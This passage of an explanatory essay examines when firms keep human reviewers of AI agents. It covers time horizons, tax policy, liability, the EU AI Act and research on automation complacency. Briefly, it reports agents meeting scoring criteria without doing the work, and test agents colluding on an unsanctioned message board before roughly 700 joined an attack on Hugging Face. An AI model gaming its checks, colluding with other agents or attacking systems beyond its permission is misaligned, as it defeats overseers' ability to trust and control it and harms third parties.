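Length may not be the right measure of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed across tasks that take people between two minutes and half an hour, though it rose steadily with length outside that range. Cutting a half-hour task into three-minute parts might therefore add nine checks while barely raising the chance of success on each part.

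#### If the risk falls as the agent goes on

An agent that has survived the first hour may have understood the task, which would make it less likely to fail in the second. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a formula that allows for this:

P = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as a run goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. Falling risk fits the data about as well as constant risk does, and Ord has said that Hamilton is probably right. With k at 0.7, a task four horizons long succeeds about one time in six. As a single run, it takes 25 units, compared with 64 under constant risk. Cutting it into parts still reduces this to 8 units plus checks. At 16 horizons, a single run takes about 2,000 units under falling risk and more than a million under constant risk.

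For a given 50% horizon, falling risk makes an agent more likely to succeed on long tasks but less likely to succeed on short ones. Under constant risk, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. With k at 0.7, more of its failures come early, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of less than six minutes. A firm that needs 99% reliability may therefore want to check the agent's work far more often than you would expect from its 50% horizon.

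### Right once and right every time

Both cost arguments depend on how reliable AI is at ordinary work, and success on hard problems is a poor guide to that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Given several tries, they could solve every group, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so consistently.

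Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. Some errors are also harder to remove with more computation. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

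However, the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The results also show that reliability can improve. The gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently was 80 points for one model and less than 8 for the best. A gap of that size still justifies a reviewer when mistakes are expensive, but nothing in the exam suggests that progress will stop there.

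### Longer horizons and lower prices

In late 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at nearly five hours. It published an update a year later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

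At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a task four horizons long today would be 0.4 horizons long next year. With a constant risk of failure, an agent would complete it on the first attempt 76% of the time. The expected cost would fall from 64 to about 5 of today's units, even if computing became no cheaper. The firm would have little reason to stop the agent partway, though it might still want someone to inspect the result.

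The price of computing has also fallen quickly. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Total bills can still rise, because agents use far more computation than chatbots. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers now spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

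Lengthening an agent's horizon makes checks less frequent than an equal proportional cut in the price of computing does. If every attempt needs a check, a check costs as much as running the agent for one horizon, and the risk of failure is constant over time, the cheapest plan is to check every 0.8 horizons. If computing became ten times cheaper, the best interval would lengthen by about 60%. If the horizon became ten times longer at the same hourly price, the interval would lengthen about fourfold. Cheaper computing has the smaller effect because it makes failed attempts less expensive, but someone still has to check which attempts failed.

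#### How far the horizons carry over to real work

A firm can learn little from a 50% horizon about when to stop checking an agent's work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the two have grown at similar rates, so the proportional gap between them isn't closing. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, meaning that some agents had satisfied the scoring criteria without properly doing the work.

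Most of the progress is on tasks whose answers software can check. METR's update also included work that requires judgement, where the results were much weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

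Results from companies' own work are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models, including two of the strongest available, on its own staff's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

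Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

Even a large gap may not last long, because the growth rate of horizons on real work matters more than the size of the gap today. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if those horizons are growing at the pace METR reports, the gap prolongs partial automation by only 18 months. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly and that the gap is widening, in which case people could keep a large part of this work for many years. A few months of data from two companies are not enough to establish the growth rate.

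### Institutions that change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate steps, each with its own limits on speed. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the work done in them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The weak results on judgement fit their view, and Kapoor told reporters that the results did not surprise him.

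Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, much as industrial workers moved from manual labour to running machines. They think firms will usually want this control because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business, though they also want regulation to support it. This comes closer to an argument that people will stay in charge than anything in Li and colleagues' model does. But Narayanan and Kapoor count audits, monitoring and automatic limits as forms of control alongside approval, so a company that relied on spending limits and monthly audits would fit their forecast even if its agents were fully autonomous.

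In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that adoption was already fast, because many professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. They also expected very capable AI to overcome obstacles that had slowed earlier technologies. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who consults a chatbot is using it for assistance, and a hospital would have to reorganise much more before it let an agent treat patients without approval. The second point depends on how capable AI becomes. Later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics wrote a joint essay, in which they agreed that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. This is advice, and a firm that follows it could still lose business to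 one that doesn't.

New firms are a harder problem for the institutional argument because they have no old organisation to rebuild. An insurer founded this year could design its claims department around agents from the start. If that made its policies much cheaper, established insurers would have to copy it or lose customers. Partial automation would then be temporary, though it could still last a long time where a newcomer needs a licence, years of claims data or a reputation for paying out.

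## The case that law and public choice set the limit

Legislators decide whether a new insurer needs a licence, and they could also decide whether its AI agents may refuse a claim without a person's approval. On this view, the amount of autonomy in an economy depends on taxes, liability rules and the kinds of AI that developers choose to build, all of which people can change. Its defenders accept that firms respond to costs, but argue that policy already shapes those costs, often in favour of automation, and that the cheapest choice for each firm can be bad for everybody.

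### Why firms may automate too much

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers without raising productivity much. Taxes can make this kind of automation profitable. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day, with $70 going to the worker and $30 to the government, and the worker would be just as happy at home with no pay. Software that does the same job costs $90 a day and carries almost no tax. The firm saves $10 by automating, but the government loses $30 and the worker is no better off, so society loses $20.

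Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate the effective American tax on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculate that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving from the 2010s system to those rates would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption, partly because the additional workers would give up time they value.

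If the government can't fix the rates, Acemoglu and colleagues favour a tax of about 10% on machines in tasks where people have a comparative advantage. Firms would then automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. Congress has since moved the other way. According to the Tax Foundation, a 2025 law permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment and software in the first year. Without it, the share they could deduct that year would have been 40% for 2025 and 20% for 2026, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America’s Economic Growth* (2025).

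A shop that pays for an agent per use can already deduct the fee immediately, as it does wages, so the 2025 law mostly helps the companies that buy the computers. Taxes on labour affect the shop more directly because they raise c, the reviewer's cost in the break-even condition. In the earlier refund example, c is $4, and the shop drops its reviewer once the agent's error rate falls below about 1.4%. Suppose taxes make up 30% of c. If the government abolished them and the shop kept the whole saving, the threshold would fall to about 1.1%. With error rates halving every year, the reviewer would keep the job for about five more months.

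Taxing profits would help even less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that a firm that keeps only a fixed share of its profit makes the same choices as one that keeps all of it, because the choices that maximise total profit also maximise the share. To change how much a firm automates, a tax has to fall on automation itself.

Managers may also automate for reasons that have little to do with productivity. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue in a Hamilton Project paper (2026) that some do it to weaken a union, or to keep for the firm the part of workers' pay that exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. A firm can gain from this even if its total output falls, so long as the owners' share rises by more. They compare two apps for low-paid workers. One guides cleaners through their work orders and explains how to remove a stain. The other, Amazon's Flex app, hires,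 monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the apps use much the same technology and differ because the employers want different things from it.

They want governments to steer developers towards AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, for instance through what public programmes buy for schools and hospitals. Joshua Gans, an economist who shares their wish for more equal outcomes, replied that he couldn't tell from the paper what "pro-worker AI" is. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs, and that Washington can't plan them so neatly. These objections are weaker against a rule requiring human approval. An official can find out whether a payment went out before anyone approved it, even without knowing which software will raise wages in ten years.

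In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) is more concerned with power. He distinguishes automation, which replaces what people do, from augmentation, which lets them do new things, and thinks that researchers, executives and policymakers all favour automation too much. He points out that if engineers in ancient Greece had automated every existing job, the Greeks would have had plenty of free clay pots but no modern medicine. Workers a business can't do without can insist on a share of the gains. Once machines replace them, they depend on whoever controls the machines and may lack the power to change the arrangement, which is the trap in the paper's title.

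If Brynjolfsson is right, a society that wants legal limits should adopt them while its workers still have leverage. But people can have political power without being economically indispensable. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet few politicians in rich democracies are willing to oppose them.

### When each firm's choice depends on the others

Autonomy can give one firm an advantage that disappears when every firm has it. In an article for the Gulf Times, Acemoglu imagines a buyer whose AI agent never accepts anything but the lowest feasible price. The seller can't persuade the agent to pay more, and may give in. The threat would be weaker if the buyer kept a person in charge who might relent. But if both sides use such agents, neither gives way, and they lose deals that would have benefited both. This motive for removing people isn't part of the break-even condition, and it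 would remain even if human reviewers cost nothing.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model a different link between firms, which runs through local spending. Their firms, such as law offices and design studios, all use AI already. Each can keep a full team of specialists to work with it or let the AI replace part of the team. Clients pay more for the team's work, so a firm with a full team keeps a larger part of each dollar of sales after paying its AI supplier. But it has to pay the team even when business is slow. Its profit is

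with a full team: b₁ × M − W

with part of the team replaced: b₂ × M − (1 − s) × W

Here M is the firm's sales, W is the wages of a full team, and s is the share of the team that AI replaces. The part of each sales dollar left after paying for AI is b₁ if the firm keeps the full team and b₂ if it replaces that share. Keeping the team is more profitable when (b₁ − b₂) × M exceeds s × W, which requires a large enough market. Market size depends on how many firms keep their teams, because employees spend part of their wages at other local firms.

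In a hypothetical town, a full team costs $100,000 and AI can replace half of it. A firm keeps 80 cents of each sales dollar with a full team and 55 cents without one. Sales per firm are $220,000 if all firms keep their teams and $180,000 if all automate.

| One firm's profit | All other firms keep their teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| If it keeps its team | $76,000 | $44,000 |
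| If it automates | $71,000 | $49,000 |

Both outcomes are equilibria because no firm gains by changing course alone, although every firm earns more in the first. The outcome the town reaches can depend on what firms expect. Firms reorganise at different times, and a firm that expects its neighbours to cut staff has a reason to cut its own.

Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. The scheme would need no public money, and the payments would stop once every firm had rebuilt its team. Carmakers already pay one another under similar rules. Those that sell too few electric cars in California or China must buy credits from those that sell more, and Tesla earned $6.5 billion from such credits between 2023 and 2025. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, automating is profitable whatever other firms do, so a government would have to keep its tax or subsidy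 permanently.

The good outcome is also fragile. If better AI let an automated firm in the town keep 58 cents of each dollar instead of 55, a firm would gain by automating even while all the others kept their teams. Both outcomes are possible only for a range of technologies, and rapid progress could move an economy past that range before a government acted. Banerjee and Wang have not fitted the model to data. Much of the effect comes from money leaving the region for a distant AI supplier, so it should be weaker for a country with its own suppliers. The specialists in the model improve the service but don't necessarily approve anything the AI does.

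### Proposals to build less autonomous AI

Some researchers would limit autonomy by not building certain systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the only level they call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code. They reviewed the benefits and risks that researchers and vendors attribute to agents, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. At the highest level they found many foreseeable harms and "no clear benefit". They would accept agents that leave people some control.

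The review sorts risks without measuring them, and its claim of "no clear benefit" is hard to reconcile with the demand for coding agents, which write and run new code every day. Its definition of full autonomy also differs from the usual one. A coding agent whose owner approves every command could count as fully autonomous, while a refund agent that has a fixed set of tools and that nobody monitors would not. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which also excludes the refund agent. A law against "fully autonomous AI" could therefore miss most cases in which a firm removes its human reviewer.

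The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argue for "tool AI". They use the term more broadly than Karnofsky did in 2012. Tegmark means AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals, which could include a narrow system that acts by itself. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to stop the development of AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. The essay's website proposes tracking the computing power that AI systems use, capping it by law and in the hardware, and holding developers strictly liable for systems that combine these properties. A company could avoid the strictest rules by giving up one of these properties, for instance by selling a capable agent that handles only insurance claims.

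Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would separate intelligence from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates how likely things are, without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. To keep the system from influencing events through its forecasts, operators could ask it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, released a mathematical safety case for such a predictor in July 2026, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

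Scientist AI would not necessarily keep people in charge. One of its three intended uses is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. Software would approve each action using a threshold set by people, so a firm could dismiss its reviewers with more confidence. Bengio doesn't expect the design to succeed on its merits alone. He told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible", and he thinks a technical solution needs governance as well.

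### What each legal instrument changes

Governments and insurers can change the values in the break-even condition for review, p × d × L > c + k, or decide for the firm whether to review.

#### Liability

Liability raises L, the firm's loss from each error, by making the firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the earlier example of an agent that pays suppliers, a $5 review prevents $35 of damage. The firm keeps its reviewer if it expects to bear more than a seventh of that damage, so even patchy enforcement could be enough.

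The type of liability also affects whether a firm keeps a human reviewer. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it may employ a reviewer mainly as evidence of care. Under strict liability, the firm pays even if it took reasonable care, so the reviewer is useful only for catching errors. If software caught more errors for less money, the firm would have a reason to replace the reviewer.

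Courts can often apply existing law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software for products sold after December 9, 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but a customer would need another basis to claim a refund that an AI agent wrongly denied.

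California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a larger test of liability. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The state sued on November 16 and alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The case concerns a developer's own test, so it may not settle who pays when a customer's agent causes harm. A win for the state would still raise the L that companies expect when they let many agents run unwatched.

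#### Insurance terms

Insurance can lower L or restore it, depending on the policy. Suppose an insurer covers 90% of the damage from wrong payments to suppliers and charges the same premium whether or not anyone reviews them. Review then saves the firm only $3.50 per payment, so the firm drops it. The insurer's expected claims rise by $31.50 per payment, which gives it a strong reason to offer a discount for review. Any discount above $1.50 per payment would lead the firm to resume review.

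Some insurers have sought to leave the risk with their customers. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion makes a solvent firm bear the full L, which gives it a reason to check its agents. It hardly affects the decision of a firm with few assets, which can go bankrupt instead of paying and leave its victims with little.

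#### Required human oversight

A legal duty to have a reviewer removes the option of going without one, as rules on cockpit crews do in aviation, but it changes none of the terms. A firm that wouldn't otherwise pay for review then has a reason to make c and k as small as the rule allows, and no reason to spend money on d.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known rule of this kind. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, but for remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A human on the loop would therefore be enough for most high-risk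 systems, and an ordinary shop's refund agent isn't high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

#### Licences and bans

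A licensing rule can reserve a decision for qualified people. This raises c, since doctors cost more than clerks, but it may also raise d. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary unless a licensed clinician, not AI alone, makes the decision. Software may still approve a claim unaided. The law requires a person where the market is least likely to provide one, because an insurer may save money by wrongly refusing a claim. Governments could also license AI systems, which would add a fixed cost to automation and, if the tests were good, lower the error rate, p.

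A ban makes an option unavailable on any terms. Illinois has prohibited AI from providing therapy since August 2025, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, but it has not become law. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill mainly targets what AI can do, so it would cover a firm that stops reviewing an ordinary agent only if the agent had one of the listed traits. *Reason* argues that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI.

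### Objections to legal limits

A country that insists on human review may lose business to one that doesn't, which is a serious problem for work that crosses borders easily. A shop in Paris could hire a company in a country with no such rule to handle its refunds. Legislators can respond by regulating what firms sell in a country instead of where they do the work. The AI Act does this by covering foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. That protects the home market, but exporters that follow the rule at home can still lose customers abroad. The website Keep The Future Human concedes that limits on the most advanced AI would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

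Military rivalry is harder to regulate than commercial competition because a state that holds back may fear defeat, which is worse than losing sales. Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that no government gains from building an AI it can't control, so the United States and China each have a selfish reason to restrain their own companies. This is a good argument about superintelligence if both governments believe in the danger, but it doesn't apply to a drone that is merely faster without an operator. The American military's policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't rule out weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. However, an army's reasons for removing people don't apply to civilian work such as processing refunds, and the AI Act exempts military systems.

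Critics of required review also doubt that it does much good. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight required. The promise of oversight can also make officials more willing to adopt a faulty algorithm. If a reviewer in the refund example caught 10% of errors instead of 70%, a mandatory $5 review would prevent only $1 of losses.

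M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator may take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. A firm might therefore keep a reviewer who catches no errors, because having one lowers the damages it expects to pay.

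Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and the public could contest the agency's justification. A regulator could apply the same idea to firms by planting known errors in the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. The rule would then require a minimum d instead of just the presence of a human reviewer. Some firms might fail any realistic test, and the regulator would then have to choose between stopping the automation and letting it run without a reviewer.

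Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, so AI firms may be unable to agree to go slower even if they would all prefer to. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

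The suit threatens private agreements much more than legislation. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a statute, even one that would restrict them all, and a firm doesn't conspire by obeying it. For the same reason, the payments that Banerjee and Wang propose would be safer if a regulator ran them. But legislation is slow, and firms that fear a lawsuit may say less in public about the limits they would accept.

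### Earlier restraint on profitable technologies

The website Keep The Future Human points out that governments have already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Few companies were making much money from space weapons or human bioengineering when the limits came in, so these cases offer little evidence about whether law can hold back something that thousands of firms want to use.

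Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a better test because they were a profitable ingredient of refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out to protect the ozone layer, and production almost ceased. When scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had risen again, atmospheric measurements helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. This phase-out was easier to achieve and enforce because a few chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, and because scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. Computing power for training the largest AI models partly resembles CFCs, since few companies make the chips. But the use of AI within a firm is harder to monitor, because outsiders cannot tell whether a clerk read a claim before approving it.

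New Jersey has forbidden drivers to pump their own petrol since 1949, so every filling station employs attendants to do what customers do themselves almost everywhere else in the country. The law has survived for more than 75 years even though self-service is cheaper and needs no new technology. Oregon had a similar rule for decades but dropped it in 2023. New Jersey's stations all bear the same cost, and few drivers will leave the state to fill a tank. A rule that a person must approve certain decisions could last in the same way for services that people buy close to home, such as hospital care. It would be much harder to sustain for refunds, which a company can process anywhere.

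## How well people supervise automated systems

Human review of automated decisions, whether required by law or chosen by a firm, does little good if the reviewer approves the bad decisions too. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, first in radar operators and later in the people who run aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. Much of their work suggests that people are poor at supervising a machine that seldom fails. If so, a reviewer becomes less valuable as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

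### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mainly concerned industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and an operator watched from a control room. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong.

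Both tasks are harder than they look. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may be a novice again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. In plants run by hand, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to respond to an alarm within seconds can't do that.

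Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned during years of manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. This is an early version of what Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop".

The irony most relevant to AI agents is that a firm installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, but this means the person supervising it can't follow each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". That is too strong for many kinds of office work, where a result is much easier to check than to produce. A clerk doesn't need to repeat an agent's analysis to notice that a refund is larger than the original order. But it fairly describes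 the task of a clerk who has to judge whether the agent was right to flag a claim as possible fraud after comparing it with a million others.

The short paper *Ironies of Automation* bases its arguments on other people's studies and on examples, such as a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Later experiments have tested most of the paper's claims.

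### Watching for rare errors

Norman Mackworth, whose research Bainbridge cites, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and got little worse after that. They were still catching almost three-quarters of the jumps after the first half hour, although Bainbridge took such studies to show that nobody can watch effectively for much longer than that when very little happens.

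Errors are harder to spot when they are rare, even for people who aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

People also watch less closely when they have other work and the machine behaves consistently. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people through four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched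 between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were doing much worse. They caught about 33% of the malfunctions the software missed, compared with 82% for those whose software varied.

When the participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very well under both conditions. So they could see the failures, but had turned their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. This is a reasonable way to divide one's time, but it creates a problem for firms. A clerk who only checks refunds may check them well, but a firm saves more if the clerk also answers the phone or supervises ten agents.

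### Accepting wrong advice

People who look at a machine's output may still give it too much weight, a tendency called automation bias. It leads them to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow the machine when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both errors with students in a simulated cockpit. Some had only instruments, and others also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

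Expertise helps people catch an automated system's errors, but not enough to make them reliable supervisors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

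Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias in teams as well as individuals and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If someone wrongly approves an automated system's output, a firm may therefore gain little by adding a second approver or telling the first to be more careful.

### Taking over after a failure

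The out-of-the-loop problem appears when the automation stops and the person has to do the work. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as finding faults and controlling aircraft. It used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better with more of it (average tau 0.51). When it failed, people who had been using more automation tended to perform worse (average tau −0.34) and to know less about what was going on.

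The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared software that only analysed information with software that also selected an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, though only two of the six measured recovery. An AI agent that asks for approval has already selected the action, so it belongs to the second, less favourable group. A shop might keep its clerks better prepared if the software gathered the evidence about a broken kettle and let them choose what to do, but they would take longer over each claim.

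The meta-analysis used only rankings, so it can't show how much worse recovery became. Most participants were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such experiments can guide design. They argue that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, and they doubt that anyone can deduce from experimental data how people will perform in a complex workplace. Their objection is strongest against using the averages to set staffing levels. To set those, a firm would have to measure how well its own reviewers recover.

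### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

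The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something other than AI may have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study that measured deskilling directly, and lists seasonal variation and changes in patient mix as other possible causes. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost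 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but searched less carefully, which would be easier to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matters most, found per examination did not change.

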